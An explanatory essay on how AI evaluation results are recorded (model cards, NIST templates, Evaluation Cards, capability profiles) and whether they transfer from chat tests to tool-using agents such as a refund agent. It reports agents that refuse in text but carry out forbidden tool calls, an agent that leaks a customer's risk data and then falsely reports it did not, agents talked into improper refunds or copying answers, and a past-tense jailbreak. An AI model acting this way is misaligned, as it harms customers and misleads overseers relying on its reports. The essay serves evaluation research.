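# Recording an AI System's Risk-Relevant Properties and Reusing Them Across Deployments

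## What it means to reuse a test result

Developers test AI products for risk before release, and often afterwards. They check whether a product will help with a cyberattack, give away private data, or make mistakes that cost people money. Testing is slow and expensive, and a single model is now used in many products, so developers, regulators and buyers record the results and rely on them later, often for a product or setting that nobody tested. But a result is established only for the conditions of the test, which usually differ from the conditions of use.

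Suppose an online shop picks a language model for its customer service. The model's developer has tested it thoroughly as a chat assistant, with people typing requests and graders scoring the model's typed replies. But the shop wants to connect the model to its customer records and payment system, so that the model can read a complaint, decide whether the shop owes the customer money, and pay it if so. Products like this are already on sale. Amazon's cloud business has added refund-processing agents to its customer-service software, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The shop has to work out which of the developer's chat results it may rely on.

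### From chat assistant to refund agent

The *model* is the trained network itself, meaning its architecture and its parameters (the numbers that training sets), which the shop leaves unchanged. The *system* is the model together with what surrounds it in use, such as instructions, tools, filters and human oversight. The shop changes nearly all of those surroundings. Much of the new material is a *scaffold*, software that splits a task into steps, calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools. The chat assistant and the refund agent are therefore different systems built on the same model. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, treats the system as the thing to audit because a model's surroundings can change what it is able to do. The paper gives the example of a model with no skill at hacking, which may gain some if its standing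 instructions include the manual for a hacking tool.

A *capability* is what a system can do at its best, and an *affordance* is what its setting lets it do. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system could do given any affordances at all, what it can do with its current ones, and what it could do with those it might yet obtain. The chat model may be able to write a valid payment instruction, but that ability is harmless with no payment system attached. If the model could email a staff member and persuade them to grant it access, making payments would be within its reach even before anyone had planned to allow it.

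Delta Air Lines made this kind of change to its app's assistant, which at first mostly answered questions and later became able to cancel trips. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) reports one passenger's complaint that the assistant confirmed her return flight while the refund receipt showed both flights cancelled. This is a single account, and the blog's explanation of the cause is a guess. Still, the earlier version could have given her the same false confirmation without her losing the flight.

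*Propensity* is how a system tends to behave when it could act in several ways. A system with the capability to pay refunds, for example, may have a propensity to pay them to angry customers who aren't entitled to them. Tests of capability are a poor guide to propensity, and vice versa. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to make claims beyond one's knowledge, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed.

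All of this is part of the *deployment context*, the users, tasks, inputs, affordances, safeguards and oversight under which a system operates. The shop's users include some people who want money they are not owed, and its inputs include database entries that customers must never see. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends narrow permissions where a system cannot do its job without some affordance. The shop could, for example, change the context by capping each payment. A *context shift* is any difference between the conditions of the test and those of use.

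A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems. *Elicitation* is the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do, and scores depend heavily on it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of tokens (word fragments) the system could use, up to 50 million. A low score under a small token limit may therefore reflect the limit more than the model, so anyone who reads "could not do this" in a record needs to know how hard the testers tried.

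*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it in the usual social-science way, as whether a relationship holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. All four vary for the refund agent. Customers replace testers, a live shop replaces a chat window, the model has tools, and the outcome of interest is a payment instead of a sentence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a further difficulty with conversations. A user's next message depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the workflow, so past conversations alone are not enough to determine what future ones will look like.

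### What happens to a refusal when tools arrive

Some chat test results seem reasonable to reuse when a model is given tools. For example, a model that could explain a written refund policy in chat can probably still read one. Refusal results are less reasonable to reuse, and researchers have tested directly whether they carry over.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. For each set, they gave a model the same underlying request in plain chat, then with tools available, then with tools and added pressure. They used fixed rules to check every tool call for forbidden actions, such as acting without authorisation or requesting protected data. They then took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available.

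| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe tool call with tools (no added pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |

Llama and Qwen are almost indistinguishable in chat, yet Qwen's refusals failed to carry over more than twice as often. A company choosing between them on chat refusals would have had no warning of this difference. Command R has the best figure in the last column, but partly because it seldom used its tools. It called one on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its figure might be much worse with a scaffold that pushed it to act more often.

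The exact percentages are not a firm basis for conclusions, because the models are modest open ones, some of them old, and the requests in the tool condition named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the access to tools. But Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same kind of failure in six models that were at the frontier at the time of testing, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs, a model refused in its written reply but carried out the forbidden action in the same interaction. They also varied a few sentences of the standing instructions, from a reminder to check authorisation to an encouragement to call tools first. That alone changed the share of runs free of forbidden calls by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected.

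A refund agent can also go wrong without being attacked. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea built one, with access to a database, files and email, for one of 12 routine tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a customer asked for a refund on a faulty headset. Her internal profile marked her as a critical risk, so the shop's policy required the agent to send the case to a supervisor and not tell her about the marking. The agent restated that rule in its reasoning, but then pasted the risk markings into its message to her and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them.

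That was one run, but the scores show the same pattern. In the Korean institute's tests of the refund task and a similar delivery task, two of the three models met between 83% and 98% of the criteria for doing the job correctly, but at most 20% of their runs were free of data-handling failures. The third model handled data safely almost every time on the Singapore-designed tasks. The shop could not have judged from a model's competence at the job whether it would handle data safely.

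### Method, result, judgement

People say that they are "reusing an evaluation" when they may be doing any of three things.

Reusing a *method* means running the same test again on the new system. The shop applies the developer's tasks and scoring rules to its refund agent. It only has to assume that the test still measures the right thing, but even that assumption can be wrong. A scoring rule that checks the text for refusals will pass an agent that writes a refusal but issues the refund anyway, which is why Gupta and colleagues scored the tool calls.

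Reusing a *result* means taking the developer's number as true of the refund agent without running any tests. The shop must now also assume that none of the differences between the two systems affects the property measured, or that it knows by how much. Baek and colleagues show how much a result can depend on details of the test setup. The two institutes shared their scenarios, models, scoring criteria and automated judge, but each built its own software to run the tests. On the six scenarios that Singapore had designed, the best model completed 35 of 60 runs both correctly and safely in Singapore's version, and 21 of 60 in Korea's. Nearly all of that gap came from correctness, since the model's safety score barely changed. I doubt anyone could have predicted which of the two properties the change of software would affect.

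Reusing a *judgement* means accepting the developer's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Standard risk management separates this from measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria to decide whether to accept the risk. The shop can reuse the developer's judgement only if the test result applies to its own deployment and the stakes, safeguards and standard of acceptability also match.

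Suppose the model misreads the refund policy in one conversation out of a hundred, both in chat and as an agent that settles 10,000 claims a week. The error rate is the same in both deployments, but the risk has to be judged again for the agent because its errors have different consequences. In chat, a clerk can correct a wrong answer when the claim comes in. The agent makes about 100 wrong decisions a week, and the money may be paid out before anyone checks them.

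A partial exception is a finding that a model could not do some harmful thing at all, however hard testers tried and whatever tools they gave it. Such a finding would support a judgement across many contexts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the less a deploying organisation knows about the conditions of use, the more it must rely on capability tests, because propensity shifts with those conditions. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The exception also would not cover the shop's agent, which must be able to pay out money.

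### Why people reuse results anyway

Testing again instead of reusing a result takes considerable work. The joint exercise by Singapore and Korea covered 12 tasks and three models, with ten runs of each combination in both versions, for a total of 720 runs. People wrote the scoring criteria for every task by hand, and human reviewers still had to read a sample of the transcripts. A shop will not do this every time it updates its software.

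Speed and limited access are also reasons to reuse test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. It also describes how a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Testing such a model once and sharing the results is more efficient than having every buyer repeat the tests, but any mistake in the shared record then reaches every buyer. Outsiders often have to rely on the developer's results, because developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves and independent researchers cannot afford to rebuild a leading model to check it. For many buyers, much of the available evidence comes from the model card, a document the developer releases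 with a model to state its uses, test results and limits.

However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. They attribute this gap to three limitations.

Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are supposed to. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach correct answers through shortcuts, which inflates its score.

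Even a sound score may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one study that the survey cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A shop might well want that tone in a customer-service agent, but it would see little sign of the added errors in the benchmark scores. Another study examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies from models with strong benchmark results.

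Testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to bypass a model's safety training.

The evaluation gap exists even when a developer releases the same product it tested. The shop faces a wider gap because it wants to apply one product's results to another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) compares this to self-driving cars, which developers assess for particular places, roads, traffic and weather. A claim that the car performs well covers only those conditions, and extending it to others requires more evidence.

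Sound reuse, then, requires both that the record state what the testers measured and how, and that the measured property still hold in the new context. The record should include which system the testers ran, what tools it had, how much effort they spent and which scoring rule they used. Even if the developer documented its chat refusal rate perfectly, the figure would mislead the shop, because refusals change when the model is given tools. And even a property that holds in every context is little help if the record omits whether the model had tools during the test.

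## What records contain and what they leave out

To judge whether an old result still applies, the shop needs a *record*. A record is any stored document or data file that describes properties of a model or system and how they were measured. Researchers and standards bodies have designed many formats for records since 2018. Together, these formats have fields for most of what the shop would want to know about a test, but most of those fields are left blank.

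### The first model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; often cited as 2019, when it appeared at a conference) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model attach a page or two on what it is for and how well it works. At the time, buyers tended to learn of a model's systematic errors only after they started using it. Commercial face-recognition products had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, who later showed with others that such products made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, already supplied datasheets showing how a part performs under different test conditions.

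A model card has nine sections. The paper fills them in for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network for classifying images, version 1, 2018, from Google and the University of Toronto |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for judging emotion |
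| Factors | Tested: gender and age group. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lighting |
| Metrics | Four error rates, all at the same decision threshold |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The training portion of the same set |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by gender, by age group and by the two combined, with 95% confidence intervals |
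| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the developers inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The paper's main idea is to break results down by factor instead of giving one average. A factor can be a group of people, an instrument such as the camera, or an environment such as dim light. Results should also cover combinations of factors, and the paper explains why with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for the factory were men.

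The breakdown showed that the smile detector's "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo collection, but that using it on a varied audience might be unwise. They added that further training on pictures of older men might help.

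They hoped many kinds of readers could use a card to make such decisions. A company could decide whether to adopt a model, and a software developer could design a product around its known errors. Policymakers could see how a model might fail people, and someone harmed by the model could use the card to seek a remedy.

A card's most valuable feature for reusing results may be that its writer lists the factors likely to matter separately from those that testers varied, and explains any difference. A card for the shop's chat model could include access to tools as a factor that would probably change the refusal rate but that nobody had varied. The shop would then know that the published rate might not hold for an agent.

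The paper's other example is a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. The card compares versions 1 and 5 on the same artificial sentences, with different identity words swapped in. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated identity words much more evenly. A buyer with only the old card would have been misled about the new model, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release.

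"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's quality depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. The paper considers it unlikely that cards will soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends using them alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

### Risk categories and standard fields

The developers of a smile detector can list its intended uses and test for those, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose language model. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) argue that model cards suit such models poorly, because many of the worrying uses are ones the developer neither intended nor foresaw. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and services. They point out that model cards have no common set of risk categories. They also thought that the long technical reports OpenAI and Anthropic had started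 to release with their models served non-technical readers badly. Reports of that kind developed into today's *system cards*, in which a developer describes the tests, safeguards and risk judgements for a release.

Their alternative, the risk profile, sorts everything under nine headings:

- abuse and misuse
- compliance
- environmental and societal impact
- explainability and transparency
- fairness and bias
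- long-term and existential risk
- performance and robustness
- privacy
- security

Under each heading, the person compiling the profile describes plausible ways any use of the system could cause harm, and what the developer has done about them. Benchmark results come next, followed by a check against eight laws and standards. Sherman and Eisenberg compiled profiles of five products, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, from public information, without the vendors' involvement.

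A summary table at the front shows whether each of the nine risks applies and whether the developer has taken any measure against it. The table is quick to read, but a tick for measures taken means only that the developer has done something beyond training the model purely for performance. It doesn't show how much the risk fell. Sherman and Eisenberg concede that yes-or-no entries also give a remote danger the same weight as an immediate one, such as racial stereotypes affecting hiring decisions. They still preferred these entries to numerical scores, which they thought would mostly reflect the compiler's biases. Since the entries are judgements more than results, the shop could use a profile to list things to test, but it would be rash to skip a test because the developer has taken some measure against that risk.

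The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses standard fields for facts about a model instead of standard headings for risks. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models. The document, NIST AI 300-1, is a July 2026 draft that NIST intends to give to the bodies that write voluntary international standards.

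The model template has eight top-level fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. The template requires only the identifying descriptors, which must contain enough information for a reader to check that the document describes the model they have. It recommends the governance field and leaves the other six, including evaluation, optional.

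The template leaves some fields optional because it has to work for every kind of model and organisation. Anyone can tighten it by publishing a *profile* (which is different from a risk profile). A profile can add subfields and make optional fields required, but it cannot relax the template. Amironesei and Dunietz supply a default profile that recommends the evaluation field and divides it into subfields, including methods, datasets, outside testers and the access they had, results for each task, robustness and statistical uncertainty. Because the default profile only recommends the evaluation field, a developer could publish no test results and still truthfully claim to conform.

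The draft covers models but not whole systems, and it excludes even the output filters that many developers ship with a model. NIST considers system documentation less mature and found too little literature on which to base a standard. It also found no principled way to decide which parts of a system to include. If the template covered output filters because they ship with the model, it would be hard to justify excluding the tools, databases and everything else the model works with.

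That is a fair reason to wait, but it leaves the record without information the shop needs. Every result in the evaluation field is about a particular system, since the tester has to choose at least some instructions and a limit on output, but the default profile has no separate entry for describing that system. A careful writer will describe it under methods, but no rule requires this, and someone in a hurry may leave it out.

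### Following one score back to its test

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation for *Evaluation Cards* and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations. They then built a public tool that collects published results and links each one to a description of the benchmark and the model. A leaderboard usually stores a model, a benchmark and a score, whereas an evaluation card gives each score a path through five levels.

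Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems.

1. The *family* is a group of related benchmarks, in this case the various versions of MATH.
2. The *composite* is a collection that someone presents as a package. This score comes from the package of 15 benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.
3. The *benchmark* is the particular test, here MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems.
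4. The *split* is a part of the benchmark, here the one labelled advanced mathematics.
5. The *metric* is the scoring rule, here accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.

So a claim that seemed to be about mathematics in general is only about accuracy on part of a 500-problem test, as one company ran it. The source matters because organisations report different scores. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, three organisations give scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 99.4% in the worked example is higher still, perhaps because GPT-5 can run with more or less reasoning effort. A buyer who required 90% would accept or reject the model depending on which organisation's score they used.

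Much of the data comes from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and repository launched in February 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards. Testing programs such as HELM and Inspect save their output in different layouts, so Every Eval Ever defines a common one and supplies converters. An entry has fields for who ran the test, whether they were independent of the developer, and settings such as the prompt wording, the output length limit and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

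The format can hold results for individual questions as well as totals, so a later reader can regroup them in ways the original tester never thought of. If a benchmark's questions came in several languages and the tester reported only an average, someone else could use the individual results to work out the score for Spanish. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down their results before release, and other people can also do this afterwards if the individual results are stored.

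Sources often name models inconsistently. One may list "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". Every Eval Ever leaves the duplicates for others to merge. The Evaluation Cards software merges them, so that one model's results are not scattered across several entries. But merging can also hide a change that a person reusing a result would need to know about, because "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, while "gpt-4" has pointed to different versions over time.

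### Putting new questions to old transcripts

Item-by-item scores show which tasks an agent failed, but not why. To find out why, an assessor needs the full transcript, including the instructions the agent received, every action it took, what its tools returned, and how the grader reached its verdict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* uses an example very similar to the shop's refund agent to show how much more a transcript can reveal than a score.

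τ-Bench Airline is a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in an airline's database, makes changes there and has to follow a written policy. The researchers examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored each agent by the share of tasks on which it could be expected to succeed five times out of five.

The researchers first checked whether the tasks were fair. They selected tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often, and used them to write a set of criteria. Language models then read the transcripts alongside the expected answers, without seeing the original grades, and judged whether each run deserved to pass. The researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were defective: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight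 gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The arithmetic implies that the agents had scored under 2% on the defective half. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers began their search among tasks that agents nearly always failed. The argument that the agents were better than their scores therefore depends on the hand check, not the size of the increase.

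The researchers then measured how often a customer could talk an agent into breaking the rules, which the original score did not cover. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for an exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old now, but the shop would want to know this about any model it was considering. An assessor could get this information from the stored transcripts without running the agents again.

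Transcripts can also expose scores that are too high. Testers have caught agents finding the answers to security puzzles in online blogs and copying a software fix from a later version of the same code. *Log analysis* agrees in principle that people should design better benchmarks, but argues that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable.

Old transcripts can only help answer questions about situations the original test included. Researchers could answer the persuasion question only because the benchmark's designers happened to include pushy customers. Transcripts of a chat test would show nothing about how a model handles a payment system. The transcripts also have to be complete, because a reader who can't see the agent's instructions can't tell a clever solution from a forbidden one. When a language model reads the transcripts, people need to check a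 sample of its labels against their own.

Reading transcripts also costs money, since one transcript can run to a million tokens and a language model may have to read it several times while the researchers refine their criteria. *Log analysis* argues that reading them is still cheaper than running more tests, because an agent has to process its growing history at every step. Developers may also withhold transcripts because published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, and because transcripts may contain trade secrets or personal information. The paper recommends removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

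### How complete the records are

Reuel and colleagues applied their tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. To count a test as repeatable by others, they required only a recorded temperature and maximum output length, plus an evaluation plan and its limits for tests of agents. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. No agent test had the two additional fields.

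Developers' entries left out more of the basic settings than outsiders' entries did. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark in the collection with results from both, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% on average. Some of the missing settings may be in a report that the software did not read. But a buyer who looks up a result in the same public sources will usually find a score without the conditions that produced it.

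They also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of 28 documentation fields filled in. This figure seems to depend mainly on which benchmarks had been covered by a program that writes benchmark descriptions automatically, so it is weak evidence of how well the benchmarks' creators documented them elsewhere. Much of the documentation comes from that program, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the fields filled in, and the others had 11%.

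Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Reuel and colleagues found that 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter include scores that differ by more than a 5% threshold. The share is 51.9% (94 of 181) among groups in which more than one organisation had a score on the same metric.

The higher figure is the better guide to what happens when two organisations measure the same thing, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative set of results. The threshold is also not adjusted for chance. On a benchmark of 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by almost 7 percentage points. Some disagreements may come from testing different models under the same name. Hugging Face, which hosts the largest open repository of AI models, reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama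 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Even if that explains the gap, a buyer who saw only one of those scores under the name Llama 3.2 could be badly misled.

Agent benchmarks are the most likely to have results from the developer alone, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. This is a problem for the shop because agent results also depend on more choices by the tester.

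In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models had a card. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had something in the training section, but only 17.4% discussed limitations and 15.4% had an evaluation section. Only 26.9% of those evaluation sections gave results such as accuracy figures, which is about 4% of all cards.

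Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that, by January 2026, 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. They also counted words related to safety and governance, using risk categories from NIST, and found that information security came up in the documentation of 288 models and harmful bias in that of 183.

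A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how many such words its card contained. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Meta and Google used more of these words, and Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer. A buyer therefore can't assume that a widely used model has thorough safety documentation.

However, word count is a crude measure of depth, and it probably makes the cards look more thorough than they are. A sentence warning that a model "may generate harmful content" adds to the count without reporting any test. Chae and colleagues found many disclaimers like this, with no description of how anyone had tested the model, what went wrong or what kind of attack made it worse. The shop would learn from such a card that the developer had thought about safety, but would have no result to reuse.

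### Whether fuller records are worth the cost

Amironesei and Dunietz describe the drawbacks of documentation as well as the benefits. It takes staff time and money, usually in proportion to how thorough it is, and it can delay releases, which matters most to teams that release updates often. A longer document is harder to read and keep up to date. It may also reveal trade secrets or personal data, or help someone attack the model. Criminals can use test results to judge whether a model suits their purposes, just as buyers can.

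Thorough records are expected to reduce the work of later documentation and decisions. Collecting the information can also bring together facts scattered among different teams, and writing down how a test covers the intended uses may show that it misses some of them.

Keeping records takes effort, but too little to excuse the most common gaps. The temperature and the output limit are two numbers that the person who ran the test normally has in a settings file. Writing a whole model card need not take long either. When Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write cards for 42 models, each took 40 minutes on average and came to about 600 words. That time doesn't include testing the models, which takes far more work, but someone who has already run a test can spare the time to write down how they did it.

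Software can write part of a record automatically. In the 2022 cards, the section on environmental impact was the one most often left out, and about 85% of those included came from tools that trained the model and then wrote part of the card automatically. If the program that runs a test also saves the settings in a shared format, nobody has to remember to record them.

Staleness is a bigger problem for descriptions of a current product than for records of past tests. A statement that a model "refuses requests for other customers' data" may become false with the next update. A record that version 1 refused 76 of 100 such requests on a given date, under given instructions, doesn't need rewriting after each update because it remains true. A reader can still misapply it to version 5, as with the old card for the toxicity classifier, so the record has to give the version and date prominently.

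Disclosure is the most serious of the three drawbacks, at least for transcripts, though it is hardly a concern for the temperature setting. Someone could use a full log of an agent breaking into a computer as instructions for repeating the attack. Controlled access makes more sense than publication for such material, and Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to contain less than those that go to customers or regulators.

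These drawbacks are a stronger argument against long public documents than against complete records of individual tests. A complete record can still describe a bad test, and any of the 25 defective airline tasks could have been fully documented. A high completeness score shows only that someone filled in the fields, and Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present it as evidence of rigorous testing.

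There is little direct evidence on whether better documentation leads people to reuse models more. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, looked for a connection on Hugging Face, where about 754,000 of 2.3 million models had no model card in December 2025. They measured each card's quality by how many words it shared with an earlier draft of NIST's templates, and compared that with the model's downloads.

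| Sample | Cards | Rank correlation between quality and downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Models taken at regular intervals from a list ordered by downloads | 16 | 0.31 |
| The most downloaded or most liked models | 39 | −0.04 |
| Models drawn from several bands of popularity, excluding the extremes | 92 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The connection is therefore weak across models of mixed popularity and absent among the most popular. This may explain why Chae and colleagues also found no connection, since all 500 of their models were popular. The 2022 data covered the whole range of popularity, and 47% of the 100 most-downloaded models with cards had an evaluation section, about three times the overall rate.

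The correlation of 0.31 comes from only 16 cards, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Sharing words with a template is a doubtful measure of quality, since a card could use all the right headings and have nothing useful under them. The word counts also look faulty, because Bajcsy and Keyrouz list words as common as "number", "available" and "base" among those that never occur in any of nearly 1.6 million cards.

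A correlation also cannot show which way the influence runs. Good cards may attract users, but popular models may also belong to organisations that can afford to write good cards. Liang and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared downloads for the three weeks before and after they added their 42 cards, and used 92 similar models without new cards to account for general trends. The new cards were associated with a moderate increase in downloads.

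A download shows only that someone fetched the model, not that they read the test results or applied them correctly to a new product. Bajcsy and Keyrouz did not run any of the models, but they suggest testing a card by having an AI agent follow it. The agent would install the software, run the model on the test data and check whether the output matches what the card led it to expect.

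## Capability profiles that predict performance on new tasks

Even a complete record of a benchmark score describes performance on only one set of questions. The score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions as well as on the system, so a buyer can't work out from the average alone how the system would do on a different mix. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to a high jumper who has cleared 85% of her attempts. Nobody could tell from that figure whether she will clear the next bar, but someone who knew she can jump two metres could make a good guess.

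In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions in which knowledge of natural science was the main difficulty. They add that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower the score to below 40%, even though the model's knowledge of science would be the same.

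The ADeLe method (from "annotated demand levels") rates the difficulty of each question on the same scales for every task. A system's answers then give its *capability profile*, the level of difficulty it can handle on each scale. If the shop rated its customers' complaints on these scales, it could compare the ratings with a model's profile and predict which complaints the model would get wrong.

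### Rating the questions

Eleven of ADeLe's 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, with one each for the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and one for everyday facts. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer. For example, a question made up of ten simple sums is harder than a single sum if all ten must be right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

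Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't need the ability, to "5+". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on all 18 scales. For every scale, GPT-4o received a written description of each level with three examples. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 is considered good.

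*Unguessability* is the percentage chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing or following obvious cues. It is 75 for a question with four options, 90 for one with ten, and close to 100 for a good open question. Zhou and colleagues keep it separate from the 18 demands because it describes the question's format rather than an ability a system needs. Without it, a weak system that guessed correctly on multiple-choice questions would seem to have abilities it lacks.

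The ratings also show what a benchmark measures, which can differ from what its designers intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of difficulty that they could miss differences between models.

### From answers to abilities

To measure a system's ability on one scale, the researchers group the questions by their level on that scale and calculate the share the system got right at each level. They leave out any question that has a higher level on another scale. If a system fails a question with level 2 for arithmetic and level 5 for medical knowledge, the medicine is probably the reason, so the question is poor evidence about its arithmetic.

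They then fit a curve of this form through the shares:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the demand level of the question, a is the system's ability and k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it would get about half of the questions at that level right if no other demand were higher. It would do better at level 3 and worse at level 5. Repeating the hardest questions would not change its ability score, because it would still get the same share right at each level.

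The paper illustrates prediction with a system that has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. It doesn't name the abilities, so the names below are hypothetical. The last row adds a task that this system should be able to do.

| | Spatial reasoning | Logical reasoning | Comprehension | Quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's abilities | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
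| Demands of a logic puzzle in plain words | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Demands of a subtly worded complaint under a simple refund rule | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

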